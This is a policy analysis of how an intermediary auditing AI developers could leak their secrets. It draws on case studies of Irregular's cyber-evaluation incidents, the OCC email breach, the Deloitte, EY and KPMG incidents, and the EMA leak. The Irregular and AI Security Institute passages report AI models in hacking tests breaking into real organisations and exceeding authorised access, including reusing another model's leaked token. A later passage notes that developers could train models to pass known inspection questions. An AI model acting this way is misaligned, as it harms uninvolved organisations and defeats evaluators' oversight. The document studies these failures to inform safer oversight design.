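Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States and is now part of how the industry tests its models. OpenAI has cited its evaluations in the technical documents for several models, and Anthropic and the British government have used its framework for scoring cyber risk, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Developers often switch off some of the usual safeguards in the models they give to Irregular, to find out the most a model could do.

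In a typical test, Irregular asks the model to break into a fictional company inside a simulated network. In the tests that went wrong, the developers had told their models there was no internet connection, but there was one. In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Some models broke into real organisations as though these were part of the test.

Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it has no evidence that anyone breached its customers' systems or leaked their data. The incidents harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The case is relevant to espionage because a single supplier's mistake caused the same kind of failure at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and a mistake that let a thief in could have spread in the same way.

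The companies have described the cause differently. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and acknowledges that both could have checked the connection before testing. OpenAI (2026) attributes its own case to a misconfigured test environment. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. These accounts are compatible, because an engineer can easily misconfigure a network if the client and the supplier have different ideas of the right setup.

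Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three incidents in three different scenarios. All three seem to have involved an open internet connection, and the unlucky company name explains only some of them.

Time pressure probably played a part, since Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests, and he mentioned time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. He added that Irregular had fixed the fault the same day. But the known cases run from January to early July, so neither Irregular nor any of the four developers noticed the fault for about six months.

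Part of the explanation is that the failures were rare. Irregular puts them at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic initially found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Hacking test logs are also full of activity that would alarm any ordinary security team, so automatic alarms help little. METR had the same problem with its stolen key.

Anthropic, not Irregular, discovered the fault. It began reviewing its old tests after OpenAI revealed a separate incident involving Hugging Face. That review missed a case from January, which Anthropic found only in August. It later scanned around 481 million transcripts for more cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In September, Anthropic confirmed that all four of its cases came from evaluations built by the same partner. Few clients of an intermediary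 would have the resources for a search on that scale, and each can search only its own records, so only the intermediary would be able to search across all of them.

### Seven weeks of separate announcements

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its review, stops its cybersecurity tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
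| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| End of July | Google learns of its incidents |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| Same week | Meta confirms an incident |
| Later in August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents from May |

Irregular privately warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and says it had notified all the relevant developers by the end of July. Such quick warnings are an advantage of sharing a supplier. If each developer had hired a different testing company and all four had made the same mistake, Anthropic's discovery would have helped the other three only once it became public.

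The public had to wait much longer for the full picture, because Google's announcement came fifty days after Anthropic's. Google confirmed its incidents only as The Wall Street Journal was reporting them. The company had felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the news had looked for months like a series of separate breakouts by different models, when much of it was one problem at one supplier. Anyone deciding in August how to respond could reasonably have focused on the models rather than the supplier.

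On 7 August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients, as Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. In its account later that month, Irregular said it had waited to publish until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google had known for weeks by then but had said nothing in public, so a reader of the account would have thought that three developers were involved.

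Security experts were unimpressed by Irregular's account. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that it contained nothing an outsider could check, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. The account gave no dates or total number of incidents. Woodward also objected to Irregular's reasoning that the cases were one incident because they had one cause.

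In Irregular's defense, it presumably owed each client confidentiality, and even the number of clients involved would have revealed a lot. There are so few frontier developers that "four", when three had already come forward, would have pointed almost directly to Google. A compliance intermediary would be in the same position after any breach. Unless its contracts specify in advance what it may publish and when, the client that least wants publicity will in effect set the disclosure date for all of them.

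Even a private warning can reveal something about a competitor. In its August statement, OpenAI said Irregular had told it about related incidents at other developers. It did not say which developers or how much detail it had received, and Anthropic had already gone public by then. Still, an intermediary is meant to keep this sort of information from a developer's rivals. Irregular has since suggested that companies agree on a framework for sharing evidence, such as transcripts, before an incident occurs, which seems sensible.

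Britain's AI Security Institute handled a similar problem more openly in the same weeks. It had deliberately allowed internet access during its own tests, and some models went beyond what it had authorised. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, a longer delay than Irregular's. But by the end of that week it had published a technical report naming the models and giving the number of incidents and the times of detection, and had promised an independent review. Nineteen events involved models from two competing developers, so an evaluator shared by rivals can still give a full and early account.

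The institute's tests also showed how two clients' work can mix. One of OpenAI's models reused an access token that the other developer's model had left where anyone could find it. Separate teams would not have prevented this, because the models came into contact over the public internet.

Irregular does not seem to have lost its main customers. OpenAI said in August that it would continue the partnership, and Google's security team said it had worked with the company on changes to its testing. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests and did not plan to restore it until it had a new way of containing them. It also promised a paper on best practice, which had no publication date in early November.

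### How their holdings compare with an intermediary's

| Supplier | What it held | What went wrong | Closest equivalent at an intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Training data for several developers; experts' personal details | An intruder downloaded data; the loss of developers' secrets is unconfirmed | Evidence about training methods; personnel files |
| Braintrust | Customers' keys to AI models | Intruders probably reached the keys | Login details for developers' systems |
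| Anthropic's contractor | Access to Mythos | Outsiders reportedly used the model | Access to unreleased models |
| Irregular | Access to unreleased models with safeguards reduced; test records | One fault affected four developers, with no theft | Access to unreleased models; test results |

An intermediary would probably hold less raw material than Mercor. An examiner checking a promise about safeguards against cyberattacks, for example, has little use for thousands of medical questions written by doctors. But the intermediary's material would be easier for a thief to use. Someone who stole four terabytes from a training-data company would have to work out what mattered, whereas an examiner's notes would already record which safeguards had failed and how serious the failures were. The notes might also cover release dates and internal incidents, which these suppliers are not known to have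 collected from their customers.

Splitting the work among several auditors would help more with failures like Irregular's than with those like LiteLLM's. Irregular's mistake could not have reached four developers if each had used a different tester with its own test environment. But five separate auditors could still lose their clients' secrets in the same week if they all installed the same compromised library, such as LiteLLM. A developer choosing an auditor would therefore need to ask what software the auditor relies on, and whether its rivals' auditors rely on it too.

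Customers could also leave these suppliers. Meta stopped working with Mercor within days, before anyone had established what was missing. A developer with the same freedom to leave a compliance intermediary could use a breach to avoid further checks, perhaps just as examiners were close to finding a problem. Without that right, it would have to keep sending secrets to an organisation that had just lost some. The contract could instead allow the developer to stop sending copies after a breach but require it to let examiners continue their work on the developer's premises.

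## The email breach at the US Comptroller of the Currency, 2023 to 2025

In April 2025, several of the largest banks stopped sending files electronically to the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) after learning that hackers had had access to its staff's email for well over a year. A national bank cannot stop working with the OCC, its regulator, as Meta was free to do with Mercor after a breach, because the law requires the OCC to examine it.

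The OCC is an independent bureau of the US Treasury. It supervises 1,010 institutions, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), and its banks hold 67% of the assets of all US banks. It fully examines each bank every 12 to 18 months, including the bank's computer security. For these examinations it collects supervisory information, which is confidential material from the firms it oversees, many of which compete with one another. This makes the OCC a close precedent for a compliance intermediary, though a very large one, with about 2,000 examiners.

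### Twenty months in the mailboxes

The intruder got in through a service account, which is meant for software rather than a person. The account had administrator rights, so it could open other people's mailboxes. On 11 February 2025, a Microsoft security team warned the OCC of unusual activity between the account and staff mailboxes. The logins came through a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location. The OCC disabled the account the next day, according to its 14 April letter to bank chief executives (OCC, 2025).

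In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported "a limited number of affected email accounts" and no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On 8 April it told Congress that the breach was a "major incident". In a news release that day, the OCC (2025) acknowledged that the emails contained highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Rodney Hood, then acting head of the OCC, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies".

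Most of what is known about the scale of the breach comes from a Bloomberg story, *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025).

| | Stated by the OCC | Reported by Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A service account with administrator rights | An administrator's account |
| Mailboxes | "A number of" executives' and employees' accounts | About 103, including those of senior deputy comptrollers |
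| Emails | No figure in its notices or its letter to banks | Roughly 150,000 |
| Start | No date in its notices or its letter to banks | May 2023 |
| Culprit | Not named | Unknown |

Bloomberg's email count and start date are fairly reliable, because its reporters saw both in a draft letter from the OCC's chief information officer to Congress. The information about whose mailboxes were accessed comes from one unnamed person. Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack* gives the start as June 2023. With either start date, the intruder had access for about twenty months.

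Nobody appears to have publicly identified the intruder. The US government had not blamed anyone by April 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury bureau notifies Congress that email hack was a major cybersecurity incident*. The Treasury had revealed in December 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered its own network, but Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the two break-ins were connected. The intruder stayed quiet for twenty months, which is weak evidence of espionage rather than extortion.

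It is also unclear what the intruder learned. By mid-April the OCC knew which messages the intruder had opened but was still working out what was in them. American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web* reported that the agency was also checking whether any of the material had turned up on the dark web. The OCC promised to tell each bank if the intruder had seen information about it, but does not seem to have published an inventory.

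Two security firms, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, found no sign that the intruder had moved from the email system into the rest of the OCC's network. The OCC had separate systems for receiving banks' files, but staff emails held enough sensitive information to make the breach a major incident. An intermediary could make the same mistake by guarding developers' documents closely but letting its examiners discuss the contents by ordinary email.

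### What the emails could reveal

Banks regularly give the OCC reports on their cyber defences and assessments of their own vulnerabilities, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). A vulnerability assessment lists weaknesses that a bank may not have fixed yet, so a thief who has one can skip much of the probing that might give an attack away. Stolen correspondence would also help a thief pose as an examiner, because it would show which documents the real examiner was waiting for.

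Marc Bleicher of the security company Surefire Cyber told Bloomberg that criminals could use the stolen emails for targeted attacks on banks or for extortion. AI developers would face the same danger, as in the earlier worked example. However, as of 15 April 2025, the OCC had not told banks whether the emails included information about their security.

Some bank officials also worried that the stolen emails might include National Security Letters, which government agencies use to ask banks for information in secret investigations. These letters can name the people under investigation, so a foreign intelligence service that read one might discover that the US government was watching one of its agents. Nobody has confirmed that any letters were stolen, but a regulator's files can contain other people's secrets as well as those of the firms it supervises.

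### The banks' withdrawal

Some banks learned how serious the breach was only from Bloomberg's report of 8 April, 55 days after the OCC had confirmed the breach. A bank that suffers a serious computer incident of its own has 36 hours to tell its regulator. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the OCC had promised all its banks an invitation to a briefing call by 10 April.

Robertson and colleagues reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had paused electronic sharing with the OCC by 15 April. Banking Dive confirmed JPMorgan's pause through its own source and cited a Wall Street Journal report that Bank of America had made a similar decision. The Paypers describes Bank of America as rerouting information through channels the bank considered more secure, a milder step than a pause. Bloomberg could not establish what Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs had done.

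These accounts rely on unnamed people, and the banks declined to comment or did not respond. But the American Bankers Association, MFA and two other trade groups later wrote, in a 9 June letter to the Treasury Secretary, that "many firms had disconnected from OCC systems" (MFA, 2025). The withdrawal therefore probably went well beyond the three banks named in the press.

The trade groups described the banks' response as routine. Banks have procedures for when a supplier suffers a breach, which include disconnecting from it and withholding sensitive data, and they applied these to the OCC. In 2023, the OCC and two other regulators had issued guidance telling banks to control the risks from outside organisations, so the OCC had little basis for objecting in principle when banks followed it.

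Former OCC lawyers disagreed about how serious the withdrawal was. David Weber, a former enforcement counsel, told Bloomberg that it signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". Carleton Goss, now at a private law firm, told Sagalow (2025) of S&P Global Market Intelligence that he did not think the banks' position was crazy, because they also owe confidentiality to other people. Weber seems to have overstated the damage, since the banks had closed one channel and the OCC still had others.

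The OCC's most important remaining way to get information from banks was through its staff on their premises. It said these examiners still had access to the information they needed. Advisers also suggested that banks deliver documents on paper or flash drives. Supervision could continue in these ways, but more slowly and probably with fewer documents.

According to the trade groups, some OCC examiners still expected banks to send sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters investigated the breach. A bank risked annoying its examiner if it refused and exposing its data if it agreed. The groups wanted regulators to suspend information requests whenever a breach occurs, which would have made the banks' improvised pause a rule.

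Citigroup carried on sharing, for which there are two explanations that could both be true. Bloomberg noted that Citigroup was under tighter supervision than its peers because of a consent order, a formal agreement to fix problems the OCC had found. The Paypers, relying on Bloomberg, gives this as the reason. But a person familiar with the matter told Banking Dive that Citigroup had never routinely emailed classified information, so it had less reason to change.

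If the consent order did keep Citigroup cooperating, the bank under the closest scrutiny was the least able to withdraw. This helps a regulator, which most needs information from the firms that worry it. A voluntary scheme for AI developers would tend to have the opposite effect, because a developer with something to hide would have the most to gain from leaving, and no order would prevent it from doing so.

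### Reconnection and a second scare

On 9 June, about eight weeks after the first reports of a pause, banks were still "reconnecting" to the OCC's systems. The OCC had given them independent assurances about some of its systems, but the trade groups warned that banks forced to reconnect before they were satisfied might have to break their own security policies. None of the named banks appears to have announced when it resumed sharing.

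The OCC's main channels for receiving bank files, the BankNet portal and its Large File Transfer system, were in use by February 2026, when the OCC had to suspend them. On 25 February a security researcher reported a flaw in BankNet and related systems. The OCC fixed it the next day but kept the affected systems offline while it looked for signs of theft (OCC 2026). After reviewing months of activity records over a weekend, it concluded that only the researcher had got in and that nobody had taken any data, and it began restoring the systems (OCC 2026).

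To reassure the banks, the OCC had asked Mandiant and CrowdStrike in April 2025 to review BankNet. Either the reviews missed the flaw or it appeared afterwards. An outsider found the problem first, as happened at METR in May 2026. The OCC had, however, set up a programme inviting researchers to look for flaws, and it handled this incident much more openly than the email breach.

### What the OCC changed

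After the email breach, the OCC reset every password and key in its Microsoft system, adopted stricter federal settings for Microsoft 365, and increased its oversight of the contractor that managed its email. It now uses three outside security firms. It has also begun aligning its own security rules with the programme its examiners use to assess banks. This addresses one of the banks' main complaints, that the OCC did not meet the standards it set for them.

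The OCC's audit rating is hard to reconcile with the breach. The OCC reports that its audit for the 2025 fiscal year gave it a Level 4 rating, which counts as effective under the federal system. The parallel audit of the Treasury's unclassified systems covered April 2024 to March 2025, according to the department's inspector general (Treasury OIG, 2026). If the OCC's rating covers the same twelve months, the agency was rated effective for a year in which an intruder had access to its email for more than ten months. The Treasury audit judged the department's wider security programme ineffective, but the details are not public. Developers should therefore be wary of treating a good audit rating as proof that an intermediary is safe.

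The biggest change came on 16 July 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agreed on a common approach to banks' most sensitive documents. Examples in their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) include network diagrams, detailed results of simulated attacks, and plans for replacing senior managers. Banks can flag such documents, and the regulators will consider reading them on the bank's premises or systems, or accepting a redacted version. But examiners can still take a full copy if their superiors agree they need one.

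The regulators also promised to tell affected banks about a serious breach within 72 hours. A working group of regulators and financial firms had recommended this in 2022, before the OCC breach began. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal Banking Agencies Adopt Coordinated Approach to Protect Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) describes the promise as significant because it creates a reciprocal obligation. Pape (2026), in *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, points out that nobody can enforce it, whereas the banks' 36-hour deadline is a binding rule.

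The joint statement's wording is also a problem, because the 72 hours begin only once a regulator has good reason to believe there was a breach and has worked out which banks it affected. In 2025 the OCC was still reading the stolen emails two months after it discovered the intruder, so the promise might not have led to an earlier warning. The Federal Reserve (2026), announcing the same policy, describes the limit as 72 hours "after discovery". On that reading, banks would have known by the middle of February. An intermediary's contracts with developers should specify when the notice period begins, since the difference could be several weeks.

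The banks' security complaints also served their other interests. In the same letter, their trade groups asked for fewer and less demanding examinations, claiming that a quarter of the extra requests banks received during an examination duplicated other regulators' requests. Duplicate copies are a security risk, but a firm that dislikes being examined also has an incentive to emphasize that risk. The OCC has since limited the number of days its examiners may spend at banks, according to *OCC's Gould limiting examiner time at banks* (Sanneh, 2026). With less time on site, examiners may find it harder to read sensitive documents there instead of taking copies.

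### Whether voluntary participants would stay

The banks could withdraw only so far because the OCC's authority did not depend on their consent. They could argue about how to deliver a document, but they still had to let examiners in. AI developers that join a voluntary scheme have no such duty. The September 2026 accord, for example, would not require a company to keep sending information to an auditor that had just lost some of it to a breach.

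There are reasons to think most developers would stay. METR and Irregular kept their main clients after their incidents. A developer that left a compliance scheme would also invite suspicion that it had broken its promises, and it might lose its assurance about what its rivals were doing. But neither METR nor Irregular is known to have lost a developer's most valuable secrets, and Meta stopped work with Mercor after a breach that may have exposed some.

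Even a temporary pause would do more harm in AI than in banking. The OCC examines a bank every 12 to 18 months, so it can probably catch up after two months of slow paperwork. An AI developer can finish testing a model and release it in less than two months. A pause as long as the banks' would also outlast the US government's 30-day early-access window, and an intermediary might have to either approve a model it had not properly checked or admit that it did not know whether the developer had complied.

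One departure could also lead to others. Each developer accepts the checks partly because its rivals do, so if one leaves, the rest may decide they are taking a risk for no benefit. The developer with the strongest security might well leave first, and its reasons would be hard to dismiss.

Developers seem more likely to stay and limit their cooperation than to leave the intermediary. They could send summaries instead of test records, or take weeks to answer questions, and give security as the reason each time, which would be true for some of them. The OCC can send an examiner to see the original documents when it doubts a bank's explanation, but a voluntary intermediary can do so only if the developer agrees or has already signed a contract allowing it. Even with a contract, the model in dispute could easily be released before a court case ends.

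## Audit firms and their regulator: Deloitte, EY and KPMG

A company listed in the US can dismiss its auditor but must then hire another, whereas a national bank cannot dismiss the OCC. Most of the largest companies choose one of the "Big Four": Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC. The auditor reads the company's private records and publishes a short opinion on whether its accounts give a fair picture, but keeps the evidence in its own files. A compliance intermediary would do much the same to check an AI developer's safety commitments.

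Each of these firms works for companies that compete with one another. In 2017, Deloitte claimed to serve 80% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, according to domain-b's *Global accounting firm Deloitte reveals cyber attack* (2017). Its auditors see results before investors do. It also advises on mergers and helps customers defend their networks, as Business Daily Africa's *Deloitte hacked, says very few clients affected* describes. It can therefore hold clients' unpublished accounts, takeover plans and details of their computer systems. These roughly correspond to the test results, release dates and security weaknesses that an intermediary might hold for an AI developer. But companies publish their accounts soon after the audit, so many of an auditor's secrets are short-lived, whereas a training method may stay valuable for longer.

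### Deloitte's email system

The Guardian revealed on 25 September 2017 that hackers had broken into Deloitte's email. They had used an administrator's account with unrestricted access to the email system, which ran on Microsoft's cloud. The account apparently required only a password, not the second login check that Deloitte recommended to its clients, according to Dark Reading's *Breach at Deloitte Exposes Emails, Client Data* (2017). The hackers seem to have got in during October or November 2016, roughly four to six months before Deloitte discovered them in March 2017.

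Deloitte may have suspected a breach sooner. In October 2016 it gave all its US employees four days to change their passwords, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a security news site that published a picture of the notice. An unnamed source told the site that the hackers had reached every administrator account and the entire email database. The picture supports the claim that Deloitte ordered the password change, but not that a breach prompted it, since companies also order such changes as a routine precaution.

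Press accounts of the damage went far beyond what Deloitte acknowledged.

| | Press reports, from unnamed sources | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| Emails within reach | About 5 million | A "fraction" of that number |
| Clients | About 350 with emails on the server | Six "impacted" |
| US government clients | Several, including the State and Defense departments | None |
| Data copied out | Several gigabytes, to a server in Britain | No sign that material had "disappeared" to a London server |

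Deloitte declined to name the six clients, according to Fortune's *Here's How Many Deloitte Clients Were Impacted by Hacking* (2017). The Guardian's longer list also included four banks, three airlines and two carmakers, but Reuters could not verify it, according to techpartner.news' *Deloitte hack affected up to 350 customers* (2017).

Both client counts could be right, because they measure different things. The Guardian's figure covers clients with emails on the server. Deloitte apparently counted only clients whose emails it found to contain sensitive information. Its team read the affected emails and looked for working passwords, personal data or other sensitive information that had an impact on clients, according to Federal Times' *Deloitte disputes reports that government clients were impacted in data breach* (2017). A client such as a carmaker might well have disagreed with Deloitte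 about which emails were sensitive. Outside experts helped with the investigation, but Deloitte does not seem to have published their findings.

AI developers could avoid this argument if their contracts required an intermediary to warn every developer whose material an intruder could have reached, even before anyone knows whether the intruder read it. This would cause some false alarms, but a developer can judge the importance of its own documents better than the intermediary can.

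Nobody claimed responsibility for the attack. Roberts (2017), in *Deloitte Gets Hacked*, thought the hackers probably wanted information to sell or to use for insider trading. Deloitte said the attacker concentrated on finding working login details, which would also suit someone trying to reach its clients' systems through Deloitte. A newspaper revealed the breach six months after Deloitte discovered it.

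### EY's database backup

In October 2025 Neo Security, a cybersecurity company, reported finding a four-terabyte file on Microsoft's cloud that anyone on the internet could download. The file's name ended in .BAK, which usually marks a complete backup of a database. According to *EY Exposes 4TB SQL Server Backup Publicly on Microsoft Azure* (Paganini, 2025), a Neo Security researcher checked the file's size and then downloaded just 1,000 bytes, enough to see that it was unencrypted. Merger documents and internet address records led the researcher to EY, though nobody is known to have stolen anything from the firm. Neo Security failed 15 times to reach the right people before getting through to EY's incident response team.

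It is unclear what the file contained. Neo Security said such backups usually include passwords, API keys and other login details, but it had not read this one because downloading the whole file would have been a crime. EY said the incident had affected no client information, personal data or confidential EY data. It traced the problem to a company that EY Italy had acquired, whose systems were separate from EY's global network, according to TechRadar's *EY reportedly leaked a massive 4TB database online*. The merger documents fit that explanation. But EY did not say in its statement what the four terabytes contained or whether anyone else had downloaded the file, and Neo Security did not know how long it had been open.

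EY said it had fixed the problem immediately. Neo Security praised EY's response but said the full fix took a week. An intermediary that grew by buying small testing companies could inherit a similar forgotten file. It would also need a well-publicised address for security reports, since METR and the OCC both learned of serious flaws from outside researchers.

### KPMG and the inspection lists

The leak to KPMG came from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, and it required no hacking. The PCAOB inspects some of KPMG's audits every year and keeps secret which audits it has chosen until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits, and KPMG's leaders badly wanted better results.

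In April 2015 Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect KPMG, was about to join the firm as a partner. On his last day at the PCAOB, he copied the files on his work computer to a personal hard drive. The files included the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year and the PCAOB's criteria for choosing them. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner responsible for audit quality, told him to remember who paid his salary.

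Sweet's friend Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader at the PCAOB, sent him another confidential document before she too moved to KPMG in August 2015. After that, the lists came from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB and had recently missed a promotion. The SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018) alleged that Wada was also looking for a job at KPMG when he leaked the information.

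| Inspection year | How KPMG got the list | State of the audits | What KPMG did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sweet brought it with him | KPMG had locked all but two of the files | Prepared its partners for the inspectors' questions |
| 2016 | Wada read 13 clients' names to Holder by phone | Reports issued, but files still open | Reviewed seven banks' files and suggested changes |
| 2017 | Wada gave Holder 47 clients' stock symbols | Still under way | Began warning partners; a colleague became suspicious |

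The 2016 list was useful because auditors had 45 days after issuing a report to assemble their final files. KPMG staff used that time to improve the files the PCAOB was about to read, and told colleagues that the review was routine. The PCAOB then did not criticize how KPMG had checked banks' general allowances for bad loans, which had been a persistent weakness. It also picked out two of the bank audits as unusually good.

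Once the leak was known, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks and found deficiencies in six, again in the checks on bad loans. The banks were different, so the comparison is not exact. KPMG also had a programme to improve these audits, which could explain some of its better results. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the leak had hidden a serious problem from the inspectors.

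In April 2016 Sweet also sent a KPMG colleague the PCAOB's confidential comments on a competitor's audit of a Spanish bank. The colleague was trying to win audit work from a different Spanish bank and could use the comments to show where the competitor had fallen short. AI developers would likewise worry that an intermediary's findings about them could reach a competitor.

The scheme ended in February 2017, when one of Sweet's warnings made a KPMG partner suspect that the firm had inside information. The partner's concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. The PCAOB (2022) found that Scott Marcello, KPMG's head of audit at the time, had heard about the leaked information in early 2016, about a year before the scheme ended, and had not taken appropriate action. It fined him $100,000, and he neither admitted nor denied the findings.

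### The penalty and the overturned convictions

KPMG agreed to pay $50 million in June 2019. According to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), the settlement also covered cheating by auditors on internal training exams, so the sum does not show how large a penalty the leak alone would have brought.

Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. Holder, Sweet and two KPMG partners pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial. In March 2019 a jury convicted them of wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, and both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

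Courts later threw out all of these convictions. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In 2022 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, ruled in a separate case that a health agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. In July 2023 prosecutors conceded, in a filing on the court's *Motion Information Statement* form, that the PCAOB's lists were not property either, because their value lay only in regulating. The court sent the case back for dismissal that December, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Judges also threw out the convictions of those who had pleaded guilty. Holder had already served eight months in prison when she was cleared in March 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

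The convictions were overturned because of how the law defines "property", but KPMG's admissions about what its staff had done still stand. The result leaves a gap in protection for AI developers. Trade-secret law protects a developer's own files, as the conviction of Linwei Ding showed, but it may not protect an intermediary's list of what it plans to check, especially if the intermediary acts like a regulator. The intermediary's founders would probably need to write penalties into its contracts or ask lawmakers to create a specific offence.

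### An inspection plan is also a secret

KPMG audited the banks, so the lists it obtained contained little about them that it did not already know. The lists were valuable because they showed where the inspectors would look. An AI developer with an equivalent list could tidy the records of one safety test and neglect the rest, or train a model to do well on the questions the examiners had chosen.

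Collecting less from developers would not solve this problem, because the intermediary writes the plan itself. But the intermediary could make the plan less useful to steal. The 2015 list reached KPMG after it had locked nearly all the files, so it helped KPMG much less than the 2016 list did. KPMG has since shortened its own limit for locking files from 45 days to two business days. An intermediary could likewise require developers to preserve their records before it tells anyone which ones it will read, or it could choose which to read at the last moment.

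### When examiners change employers

Sweet, Holder and Wada each had legitimate access to confidential PCAOB material at some point, so stronger login security would not have stopped them. The PCAOB might have noticed Sweet copying a whole computer's files to a personal drive, but it had little chance of noticing Wada reading 13 names over the phone. By then it had assigned Wada to inspect a different audit firm, yet he could still get KPMG's list. Limiting each list to the staff assigned to that firm, as METR does with its evaluations, would have made the leak harder.

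A former examiner who has spent a year reading several developers' files will remember which training methods worked, even without taking any documents. If one of those developers then hires that person, it may learn about all its rivals at once, perhaps without anybody meaning to break a promise. This correlated loss would leave no break-in to investigate. Vetting and limits on later employment can reduce the risk, but an intermediary needs people who understand frontier models, and many of them will want the option of working for a developer again.

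Wada was angry with his employer and wanted a job elsewhere. A state intelligence officer posing as a recruiter could look for people with the same motives and exploit them.

### Confidentiality duties and why clients stay

The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the body behind SOC 2, generally forbids accountants to disclose a client's confidential information without the client's consent, with exceptions such as court orders. PCAOB staff also have confidentiality rules, which Sweet broke. Federal law restricts what the PCAOB can publish, so the public version of its *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) leaves out parts of the full report. These duties give a client grounds for complaint if an accountant discloses its information, but they help less after a break-in, when the client may not know that anyone has read its files.

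No major client appears to have publicly left Deloitte, EY or KPMG because of these events, though some may have left quietly. KPMG was still auditing enough public companies in 2025 for the PCAOB to inspect it, and Deloitte said in 2017 that the breach had not disrupted its ability to serve clients.

The most likely reason clients stay with an auditor after a breach is that they have few good alternatives. The law requires a large public company to have an auditor, and only a handful of firms can do the work. Some of those may be ineligible because they sell the company other services that would compromise their independence. Changing auditors also takes months and gives another firm a copy of the company's secrets, while the old firm keeps its working papers, normally for seven years under US rules. A client that left Deloitte after the breach would therefore have had secrets at two firms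 that a thief could target.

The harm from each incident was also hard for clients to see. Deloitte told only six clients that the breach had affected them, and EY said no client data was involved. The KPMG leak mainly hurt the PCAOB and the investors who rely on its inspections, so KPMG's clients had little reason to leave over it.

An intermediary for AI developers could have an equally secure market position, especially if all the leading developers agreed to use it. That would help it survive a breach and keep checking the developers' commitments. But it would worry less about losing clients, and so have less reason to spend money on protecting their secrets.

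## The European Medicines Agency and the stolen vaccine files

Hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in late 2020. The EMA assesses new medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission authorises them on its advice, so drug companies had even less choice about sharing confidential documents than Deloitte's clients did. At the time, the EMA held such documents on competing covid-19 vaccines that governments everywhere were trying to buy. The hackers took documents about two of these vaccines, and someone later published a selection online in a misleading form.

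EMA held competing companies' secrets during a technological race that mattered to states, much as a compliance intermediary for AI developers does. But it also had a say in whether the companies could sell their product, which the auditors that AI developers are now hiring do not.

### What a licensing file contains

A company that wants to sell a medicine gives EMA a file on what the medicine does, how it performed in trials and how the company makes it. These files are very long. *Open data 5 years on*, a study of requests for EMA's records, describes 16 trial reports on the flu drug oseltamivir that ran to 25,453 pages. The US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't release trial reports like these, but EMA does on request, so a competitor would probably learn most from the part of the file on manufacturing.

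EMA needs that part because the product a factory makes for sale may differ from the one the company tested in trials. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a viral protein, and broken strands may not work. In November 2020 EMA's scientists saw that about 78% of the mRNA was intact in batches made for trials, but only about 55% in batches made for sale, according to *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal The BMJ. EMA raised two "major objections" with Pfizer.

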